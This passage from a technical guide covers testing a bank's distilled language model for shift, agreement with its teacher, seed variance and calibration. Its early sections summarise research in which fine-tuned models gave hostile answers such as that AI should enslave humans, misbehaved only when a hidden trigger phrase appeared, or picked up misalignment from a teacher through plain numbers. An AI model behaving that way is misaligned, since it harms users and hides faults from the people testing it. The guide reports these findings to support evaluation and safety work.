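They also propose using KL divergence to measure how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of its Instruct counterpart. This can only be a warning sign, because someone still has to read the model's answers to find out whether they are worse. In their results on prompts that test for toxic language, a 1.5B distilled model and one trained by reinforcement learning had similar divergences (357 and 346). But average toxicity was 20% for distilled models and 31% for those trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 18% for Instruct models.

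### Side effects that the training data doesn't suggest

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appear in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

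The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model showed no such change. The effect also varied between models, and was much weaker in an open Qwen model and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a certain phrase. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when the phrase was present, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

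The study concerns narrow training in general, not just distillation. A bank's transfer set is unlikely to contain anything that bad, but replies that subtly mislead customers about fees would be a reason to look for wider effects.

Imitating a teacher can also give a student traits that nobody could find by reading the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. This copy then named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a misaligned teacher also made some students misaligned.

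The effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change a. Close to the starting point, this changes the teacher's outputs on the training inputs by Ja, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts from the same weights and minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJa. The product of this step with a is

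aᵀJᵀJa = ‖Ja‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are, the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, and it normally takes the student some way towards it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In an open Qwen model, Cloud and colleagues could transmit a preference for only some animals. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress the effect. The attempt described earlier to pass on memorised science answers through numbers alone produced a difference of only three questions.

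A small student of a large teacher doesn't normally have the teacher's starting weights. R1's students, for example, started from Qwen and Llama models, while R1 itself started from DeepSeek-V3. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes one copy of a model and uses that copy's outputs to train another copy.

### A test plan for the reply writer

The bank should give the same prompts to the teacher, the student and the student's starting model. If the starting model is a base model that can't hold a conversation, its Instruct version is a useful fourth. The prompts should range from new examples of the training task to work that the student never practised. With invented numbers, the share of acceptable replies might look like this:

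| Prompts | Starting model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions like those in the transfer set | 61% | 90% | 92% |
| The same questions in a new form, such as three in one message | 58% | 70% | 89% |
| Related work, such as adding up fees or summarising a complaint | 66% | 52% | 88% |
| Unrelated work, such as translating a recipe | 64% | 45% | 90% |

On questions in a new form, the student scores 12 points above its starting model but 19 below the teacher, so its training has only partly carried over. The natural remedy is more varied prompts in the transfer set. On related work, it scores 14 points below its starting model, so the training has damaged an ability that model had. The bank should test earlier saved copies of the student before concluding that the student is too small. The importance of the last row depends on whether customers can get such requests through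 to the service.

Staff should grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and should count wrong facts, wrong formats and unfinished replies separately. They also need prompts that test behaviour accuracy doesn't measure: prompts in which only the customer's name or nationality differs, requests for another person's details, harmless questions that sound risky, and questions the student has no way of answering. A few open questions unrelated to banking would help catch broader changes. The bank should run all these tests with and without the fixed instructions that the service adds to each message, since some problems may appear only with those instructions.

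One run per prompt isn't enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran one of the R1 students on AIME 2024 more than 20 times. The student's scores ranged from 56.7% to 80.0% (17 to 24 of the 30 problems) and averaged about 70%. Averaging several runs removes most of that variation but doesn't make up for having only 30 problems, so the bank should use its grading time on more prompts before more runs of the same ones.

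## Measuring agreement with the teacher and between training runs

Bank staff can apply what they have learned about the teacher's mistakes to the student only if the two models tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. They can apply what they then learn about the student to its next version only if retraining produces much the same model. Accuracy does not measure how closely the student agrees with its teacher or with a retrained version of itself.

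### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's, whether or not those outputs are right. The simplest measure is top-label agreement, the share of inputs on which both models give the same answer. Another is the average KL divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's on new inputs, which also reflects differences in confidence. In the vase example, the divergence was 0.089 at T = 1, even though both models answered "refund".

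Suppose the bank trains a second student with the same recipe and a new random seed, and it also gets 78% of the shifted messages right:

| Shifted messages | First student and teacher | First and second student |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 680 |
| Only the first student right | 40 | 100 |
| Only the other model right | 140 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same class | 50 | 60 |
| Both wrong, different classes | 30 | 60 |
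| Agreement | 79% | 74% |

The two students are equally accurate but give different answers to 260 of the 1,000 messages. The first student agrees with the teacher more often than with the second student, even though both students were made the same way.

Agreement depends partly on accuracy. If two models are right on 78% and 88% of the messages, they must agree on between 66% and 90% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore also measured how often a teacher agreed with another teacher's student, and it was often almost as often as with its own. The bank could use its small label-trained model as a similar control. If that model agrees with the teacher on 78% of the shifted messages, the student's 79% isn't evidence that it learned behavior specific to the teacher.

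### Why students don't copy their teachers exactly

Stanton and colleagues distilled a small digit-recognition network into one with the same architecture, using plenty of images, and the two agreed on over 99% of test images. With a larger network, ResNet-56, and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even after they added artificially generated images to the transfer set. On film reviews, which had only two possible labels, agreement was 86%.

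To test whether the transfer set was causing the student to disagree with its teacher, one study tried many ways of altering the training pictures, using a more accurate teacher made of five networks. The best method reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping.

The evidence for a training failure is stronger. A student using a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of its training pictures. Training for about 17 times as long raised this to 83%. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement on the training pictures rose to nearly 100%. With 25% teacher weights, training led to a different and worse solution. This method doesn't work for a student smaller than its teacher, because the teacher's weights don't fit it.

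Closer agreement with the teacher doesn't always make a student more accurate. The ResNet-56 student was more accurate than its teacher when the transfer set was small, which is only possible if the two disagree on some inputs. Adding pictures to the set raised agreement, and the student's accuracy fell. With a teacher made of three networks, which was more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy both rose slightly. The bank's teacher leads its student by 10 points on shifted messages, so closer agreement on those messages would probably help the student.

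In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models to check how much of a student's resemblance to its teacher comes from distillation. Their controls included an independently trained model with the same starting weights and a student of a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. Students distilled from a real teacher often resembled it only slightly more than the controls did. The fake teacher often produced the largest gains in accuracy, so a student that improves with distillation hasn't necessarily learned anything specific to its teacher.

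Where students did clearly resemble their teachers, agreement rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern. Some of the difference is expected, because a control model usually gets the teacher's correct answers right anyway, which leaves little room for agreement on them to rise. But anyone who uses disagreement between student and teacher as a warning would miss the errors they share, such as the 50 messages in the table above that both models put in the same wrong class.

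The language models in that study were tiny. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled larger ones, Qwen and Llama models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation helped the smallest models most. On six mathematics tests, the rank correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher ranged from −0.63 to −0.09, but only two of the six values were statistically significant. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that effective students depart from their teachers' answers.

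That conclusion may go too far. A student and teacher that both get nearly everything right must agree on most answers, so a negative correlation between agreement and final accuracy would be odd. The paper may have instead correlated agreement with the improvement from distillation, as it does for other factors in related analyses. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether accurate students agree with their teachers. The paper also found almost no link between performance and how closely a student's written reasoning matched the teacher's, but it measured the match by overlap in wording, which gives a low score to a correct solution phrased differently.

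### How much training runs differ

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. The models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

The models diverged on HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that only swap subject and object. But no model got more than 4% right on pairs with passive sentences such as "The senators were helped by the managers". Agreement between runs can therefore mean that they all fail in the same way.

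According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that did well on these pairs and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss separated by higher loss. Further training on the same data is unlikely to move a model between basins.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use, where a shortcut improves the ordinary test score and so every run should learn it. If transaction references mislead all the bank's students, the bank has to change the transfer set. If they mislead only some, the training procedure can already produce a good student, and the bank needs a test that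 identifies one.

Ordinary validation does not reliably show which training run will do best on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, close to zero. The correlation between MNLI accuracy and accuracy on sentences with spelling errors was about 0.4, so choosing the best model on MNLI would have helped a little there.

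They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ObjectNet, the classifiers' accuracy averaged 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, yet any two disagreed on 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Retrained versions of a larger model, pretrained on far more data, disagreed less often, but their disagreement still nearly tripled, from 9% on the ordinary pictures to 25% on ObjectNet. Training any model carries this risk, but here it falls on the student because the bank will retrain the student, while the teacher stays the same until its maker updates it.

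Differences between training runs can begin in pretraining. Yang and Park (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 2026) pretrained 278 small models on artificial data about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using examples that never combined the Americas with the rest of the world. On examples that did combine them, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. The fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect.

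Yang and Park also tried to improve two bad models by distilling from a good one before fine-tuning. Matching the good model's output probabilities raised agreement on ordinary text from 81% to 83–84%, but accuracy on the mixed examples stayed at about 7%. Matching its internal activations, before and during fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 27–28%. In language models of 160 and 410 million parameters, they partly reproduced the benefit of matching activations. High fidelity on familiar inputs may therefore be weak evidence of fidelity on unfamiliar ones, and the bank should try more than one pretrained starting model if it can.

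Recent distilled language models don't always vary this much. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one three times by the standard on-policy method, and the students averaged 44.44 ± 0.16 over five benchmarks. Averaging over benchmarks smooths out some variation, though. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also used three seeds, and one of its students scored 80.2 ± 5.4 on a single reasoning task.

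### What one sampled answer does to a student

When the teacher samples its answers, the sampling adds randomness beyond that from the seed. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate the variation in one student's answers from the differences between students. Ideally, each student's answers would vary as the teacher's do, and the students would not differ from one another. They argue that training on one sampled answer per question makes each student's answers too uniform and leaves the students different from one another.

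Suppose a customer asks how long a refund takes, and the teacher says three days 60% of the time and five days 40% of the time. If each student sees one sampled answer and memorises it, about 60% of students will always say three days and the rest will always say five, so the teacher's uncertainty becomes disagreement between students. With many similar questions in the transfer set, a student would see both answers and could learn the mixture, so the effect should be worst for unusual questions.

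Cui and Pei work out the differences between students exactly for linear regression. The teacher's answer to training input xᵢ is the number yᵢ = xᵢᵀθ + εᵢ, where θ is the teacher's weights and the εᵢ are independent random errors with variance σ². The student fits these answers by least squares. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X, its weights are

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = θ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

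On average the student recovers the teacher's weights, but the second term depends on which answers the teacher happened to give. The variance of the student's prediction for a new input x is therefore

σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

This variance measures how much students differ if each learns from fresh answers. It grows in proportion to the teacher's noise and also depends on the input x. With a single feature, it is σ²x² / Σxᵢ². If 100 training inputs all have the value 1, the variance is σ²/100 for a new input of 1 and σ²/4 for a new input of 5. So students can differ widely on distant inputs even when they nearly agree on familiar ones.

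Sampling the teacher k times per input and training on the average reduces this variance. Summing k independent answers multiplies the variance by k, and dividing the sum by k divides the variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the variance between students also falls by a factor of k. Four answers per input would halve the typical difference between students. Averaging doesn't correct errors in the teacher's mean answer.

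The evidence from language models is weaker. Cui and Pei used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2 into DistilGPT2, both 2019 models. Training on five answers per question instead of one raised the students' average similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353, and methods that combined the answers reached 0.365. But the variance between students rose from 0.015 to 0.017, despite the paper's conclusion that such methods make students more stable.

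It is also unclear whether distillation narrows each student's answers. In one experiment, students' answers varied less than the teacher's. In another, 20 students with the same teacher answers and starting weights were nearly identical to one another, but each one's answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei attribute this extra variation to the fixed teacher answers, but that explanation isn't convincing because every student in the first experiment also trained on one fixed answer per question. The second experiment does show that the differences between students came mainly from factors the developer can hold fixed. Fixing them makes a result repeatable, but the resulting student may still be worse than other runs would have produced.

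### Testing several students

The bank should train several students, changing the seed each time, and put all of them through the shift tests. For the reply writer, it should also sample new teacher answers for each run. Five runs of the sorter might give these invented results:

| Run | Ordinary messages | Shifted messages | Agreement with teacher, shifted | Drop when staff add a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
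| 1 | 94.0% | 78% | 79% | 20 points |
| 2 | 93.8% | 78% | 77% | 8 points |
| 3 | 94.1% | 71% | 73% | 34 points |
| 4 | 93.9% | 80% | 82% | 12 points |
| 5 | 94.2% | 76% | 77% | 23 points |

The five students' ordinary scores differ by less than half a point, but their shifted scores differ by 9 points. The student with the lowest ordinary score is the least misled by references. Chance in the choice of test messages would explain some of the 9-point spread. If the students were equally accurate overall, and for any two of them exactly one was right on 20% of messages, their scores on 1,000 messages would typically span about 2.3 points. The usual margin of error for a single model doesn't cover differences between training runs, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variance between runs was about twice the variance from sampling the test.

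The bank should report the whole range, 71% to 80%, because five runs are too few to show how bad an unlucky one can be. If the runs differ only by chance, a sixth has a one-in-six probability of scoring below all five. The bank can still use run 4, but it should test it again on new shifted messages, since the best of five scores is probably partly luck.

Choosing the training run that scores best on ordinary messages may not produce a better model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the standard-size BERT 1,000 times on one task, and the 15% of runs with the best validation scores beat the average on test data by only 0.09 points. Runs of the larger BERT varied much more, and their validation scores predicted test performance better. Reusing a seed that worked well on another task may not help either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025)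 compared five seeds, including the popular 42, and none was consistently best across tasks.

Each time the bank retrains the student, for example to add a class for a new product, it should repeat the shift tests, because the earlier results apply only to the model that was tested. Reusing the old seed doesn't guarantee the same behavior, since the new data changes training. The bank should also run the old and new students on the same messages and read those that only the old one got right. Two versions that both score 78% could still differ on a quarter of the shifted messages, as the first two students did.

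## Measuring calibration under shift

The bank's student gives a probability with every answer. If those probabilities are reliable, staff can check only the answers with low probabilities, even on new, unlabelled messages. The student got 22% of the shifted messages wrong, and the harm from these errors depends partly on whether it gave those answers low probabilities.

### Expected calibration error

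A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), testers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With invented confidences, the student's answers might look like this:

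| Messages | Number | Mean confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, high confidence | 900 | 0.97 | 870 (96.7%) | 0.003 |
| Ordinary, low confidence | 100 | 0.70 | 70 (70.0%) | 0 |
| Shifted, high confidence | 700 | 0.97 | 602 (86.0%) | 0.110 |
| Shifted, low confidence | 300 | 0.70 | 178 (59.3%) | 0.107 |

The ECE is 0.003 on ordinary messages and 0.109 on shifted ones (0.7 × 0.110 + 0.3 × 0.107). The student's average confidence falls under shift, from 0.943 to 0.889, but its accuracy falls much further, from 94% to 78%. Staff who checked only the 300 low-confidence answers would miss 98 of the 220 errors.

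A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's below it and an underconfident model's above it. Both of the student's points for shifted messages lie below the diagonal, so it is overconfident on them. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite images, also reports mean confidence minus accuracy. For the student this is 0.889 − 0.780, or +0.109, which equals the ECE because the student is overconfident in both bins.

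### How the choice of bins changes the result

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives 150 messages a confidence of 0.60 and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 150 a confidence of 0.80 and gets 60% right. If all 300 messages fall in one bin, confidence and accuracy both average 0.70, so the measured gap is zero even though confidence differs from accuracy by 0.20 in each group.

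Narrow bins hold few messages, so they can show calibration error even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives ten messages a confidence of 0.70, it will get seven right on average, but often six or eight. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.11, as large as the student's ECE.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this second bias is larger for less accurate models. When the paper compared versions of one image classifier, the more accurate versions looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. The bank's student is less accurate than its teacher on shifted messages, so binning could account for part of any difference in their ECE. The bank should use the same bins for both models, put equal numbers of messages in each bin, and check that the result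 holds with different numbers of bins. ECE figures from different papers are often not comparable, since one may use 10 bins and another 100.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. For each message, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others:

Brier score = average over messages of Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

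The Brier score ranges from 0 (best) to 2. For the message about the broken vase, the teacher's score is 0.124² + 0.118² + 0.006², or about 0.03, and the student's is about 0.07. Some papers, including *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), divide the sum by the number of classes. With the bank's 20 classes, that would make each score 20 times smaller.

The Brier score also penalises confidence that carries no information. The table illustrates this with a simpler version of the score, which compares the confidence in the chosen answer with 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table assigns every message the mean confidence of its group.

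| Confidence on the shifted messages | ECE | Simplified Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own: 0.97 or 0.70 | 0.109 | 0.169 |
| The same for every message: 0.78 | 0 | 0.172 |
| Corrected within each group: 0.86 or 0.593 | 0 | 0.157 |

Giving every message a confidence of 0.78 produces a perfect ECE, but staff could no longer tell which answers to check. The Brier score is worse than the student's own. Ovadia and colleagues cite a formula that explains the difference:

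Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is 0.78 × 0.22, or 0.172, and in this version depends only on accuracy. Resolution, here 0.015, measures how well the confidence levels separate messages with different accuracy. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty. It is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, here 0.012. The student's score is therefore 0.172 − 0.015 + 0.012 = 0.169. Assigning every message a confidence of 0.78 would remove the penalty but also the resolution.

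Because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, a less accurate student will usually score worse than its teacher even if both are perfectly calibrated. The bank should report accuracy, ECE and the Brier score together.

### Early results on images and text

Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. When they distorted pictures in 16 ways at five strengths, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant chosen after training, gave a low ECE on normal or mildly distorted pictures but not on strongly distorted ones. Averaging the probabilities from several separately trained networks worked better. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion, so extra capacity alone doesn't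 explain the advantage of using several networks.

For language tasks, Desai and Durrett (*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, 2020) compared BERT and RoBERTa with two much smaller models that had not been pretrained as language models. They trained each model on one dataset per task and tested it on that dataset and a less familiar one. The table gives the ECE on SNLI, one of the familiar datasets, and on all three unfamiliar ones.

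| Model | Parameters | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | Twitter paraphrases | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 382,000 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.098 | 0.404 |
| ESIM | 4 million | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.084 | 0.196 |
| BERT | 110 million | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.119 |

SNLI and MNLI both test whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest model was the best calibrated on SNLI, but its ECE on MNLI was more than twice RoBERTa's. A bank that compared a small model with a larger one only on familiar messages could therefore misjudge which is better calibrated on unfamiliar ones. The pretrained models were again better calibrated on HellaSWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, but they had no clear advantage on pairs of tweets.

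BERT and RoBERTa differ from the other two models in both size and pretraining. But BERT and RoBERTa are the same size, and RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, had a lower ECE on five of the six datasets. This suggests that pretraining matters. Larger size may not help in itself. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites a 2021 study by Dan and Roth in which smaller pretrained models gave more reliable predictions.

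Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. In most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet pictures but better calibrated under shift. Size didn't explain the differences between families, and the paper suggests that architecture matters more. The best-calibrated families, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolution, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

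### Pretrained models in 2025

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* also found that more pretraining data didn't consistently improve calibration. After temperature scaling, one model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. That test used ordinary ImageNet images, but *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tested calibration under shift and found that pretraining improved it, while larger model size didn't.

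The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks, including grading eye disease, recognising wildlife and finding tumours in tissue samples. Most of the shifts were real, such as a new scanner, country or hospital. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models such as CLIP. The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated on both familiar and shifted pictures, whichever method the researchers used to correct confidence after training. Their advantage in Brier score was especially large, though part of that came from higher accuracy.

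In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image models with three older ones and found the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. On newly gathered photographs, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

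The improvement under shift comes partly from two errors cancelling out. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as it becomes less accurate. Temperature scaling on ordinary pictures corrects the initial underconfidence, which then no longer offsets the drop in accuracy. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on those pictures to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer models, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion.

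Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned models on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The convolutional networks were now the best calibrated, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues had found on web photographs. When they distorted the skin photographs, ECE rose for every design, including the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues suggest that the newer models' robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. A student that starts from a well-calibrated general model could likewise lose that good calibration on specialised messages.

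### Satellite images and text in 2026

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image encoders, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and most of the rest on everyday photographs. They kept the encoders fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each for four tasks. On clear pictures, the two groups had nearly the same accuracy and calibration. When the researchers added artificial cloud at the third of five strengths, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite-pretrained group and 0.241 for the general one. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clear pictures did not reduce ECE, which was 0.403 and 0.251 after scaling.

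Pretraining on the right kind of picture therefore didn't protect calibration in this comparison, though the two groups also differed in architecture and size. Good calibration on clear pictures didn't protect it either. The rank correlation between an encoder's ECE on clear pictures and its ECE under this much cloud was only 0.07, whereas Minderer and colleagues had found that the models best calibrated on ordinary pictures usually stayed best under shift. The new correlation is imprecise because it comes from only 16 encoders, but it is a good reason not to choose a student by its ECE on ordinary messages.

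The closest published comparison to the bank's is *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026). It compares DeBERTa, a classifier fine-tuned for each task, with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from any list of options without training on the task. On ordinary test data, their ECEs were:

| Task | Jev | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.007 | 0.013 |
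| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 0.036 | 0.030 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| Hate speech | 0.279 | 0.141 |
| Type of question | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Results differ much more between tasks than between models. Averaged over many changes in class proportions, Jev's ECE rose by at most one percentage point more than DeBERTa's.

None of these studies compares a student with its own teacher. Most compare small models or models trained from scratch with pretrained ones, or pretrained models with each other. They suggest that the bank should start from a pretrained student, but they don't show how much worse its calibration will be than its teacher's. Distillation may also change a student's confidence. To separate these effects, the bank should measure calibration for all four models in its earlier comparison. If the small model trained on labels also has an ECE near 0.11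 on the shifted messages, distillation probably isn't the main cause of the student's poor calibration.

### Choosing a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct the student's calibration. The bank divides all the student's scores by a constant T, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on labelled messages the student hasn't trained on. As in distillation, a T above 1 flattens the probabilities. The student's answers stay the same because the division doesn't change which score is highest.

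The choice of messages for fitting T matters more than the method. For simplicity, suppose the student always divides its probability between two classes. A confidence of 0.97 then becomes 0.85 at T = 2, and 0.70 becomes 0.60. The effect on ECE would be:

| T | ECE, ordinary messages | ECE, shifted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.109 |
| 1.4 | 0.045 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.010 |

Fitting the temperature T on ordinary messages would give a value close to 1, so the student would remain overconfident on shifted messages. Fitting T on shifted messages would correct this but make the student badly underconfident on ordinary ones.

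Desai and Durrett found the same conflict in real models. BERT's best temperature rose from 1.20 on SNLI to 1.41 on MNLI, a mild shift, but from 0.99 on SWAG to 3.61 on HellaSWAG, a harder version of the same task. Temperatures fitted on the familiar data therefore cut BERT's ECE on MNLI from 0.070 to 0.036 but did not reduce it on HellaSWAG.

The bank knows which customers came from the acquired bank, so it can avoid the trade-off by fitting a separate temperature for each group. It can use half of the labelled shifted messages to choose T and the other half to check the result.

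That doesn't help with shifts the bank hasn't yet seen. For those, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* recommends adding some unrelated data to the set used to fit T. The researchers added about one picture of a texture for every ten ordinary pictures, and gave each texture a target with equal probability for every class. Confident answers on the textures then increase the cross-entropy, which pushes T up. The bank might add recipes or match reports with a target of 1/20 for each class, and T might end up around 1.4.

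This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose pictures look nothing like textures. However, it raised ECE on familiar pictures in several tasks, as in the middle row of the table. More elaborate corrections did no better when they also used the textures. The study did not test the method on text, so the bank would need to check it on its shifted messages.

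Label smoothing has a similar drawback. It lowers the training target for the right class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. In Desai and Durrett's tests, label smoothing lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 0.119 to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG from 0.018 to 0.088.

Averaging several models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted pictures in the eight-task study. The bank has already trained five students with different seeds, so it could average their probabilities if running all five is practical. Before averaging, it should fit a temperature for each student on ordinary messages alone, because adding unrelated data often made the averaged models worse.

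### When class proportions change

Even a perfectly calibrated student becomes miscalibrated when some classes become more common. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with an example in which one of two equally common classes rises to 80% of cases. A case that looked equally likely to belong to either class should now get a probability of 0.8 for the more common one.

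If the messages within each class stay the same, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write p(y) for a class's old share of messages and q(y) for its new one. Then

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × q(y) / p(y)

and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. In the card-skimming example, lost-card messages rose from 8% to 30%. Suppose the student gives a message a 0.40 probability of being about a lost card. Its weight becomes 0.40 × 30/8 = 1.50, and the weight of all the other classes together becomes 0.60 × 70/92 = 0.46. The corrected probability is 1.50 / 1.96, or 0.77. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the student's answer.

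If the bank doesn't know the new proportions, it can estimate them from unlabelled messages with an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm takes the old proportions as its first estimate. It then corrects each message's probabilities using the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

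This works best if the student is already well calibrated. Iqbal and colleagues first used labelled data to fit a temperature, plus a constant for each class, and then ran EM on the shifted data. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes the first step as an extension of temperature scaling. On the hate speech task, EM alone lowered Jev's ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while the two steps together lowered it to 0.071. On the two tasks with the worst calibration, the combination was the best practical method in 13 of 14 cases. Temperature scaling alone was less dependable when class proportions changed.

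A prompted teacher has no training class proportions from which to start EM, so Iqbal and colleagues used the average of the model's probabilities on a set of unlabelled examples. This lowered Jev's ECE on shifted financial news from 0.107 to 0.089. Starting from the true proportions instead raised ECE to 0.172, because EM then treated the model's existing bias towards certain classes as a change in the data.

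The bank can also estimate the student's calibration error after such a change without labelling new messages, by reweighting the old labelled data as in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023). Here each lost-card message would count 30/8 = 3.75 times and every other message 70/92 = 0.76 times. If the bank instead builds a test set by resampling messages in the new proportions, it should resample another in the old proportions for comparison, because resampling alone raised ECE by up to 1.4 percentage points in the tests by Iqbal and colleagues.

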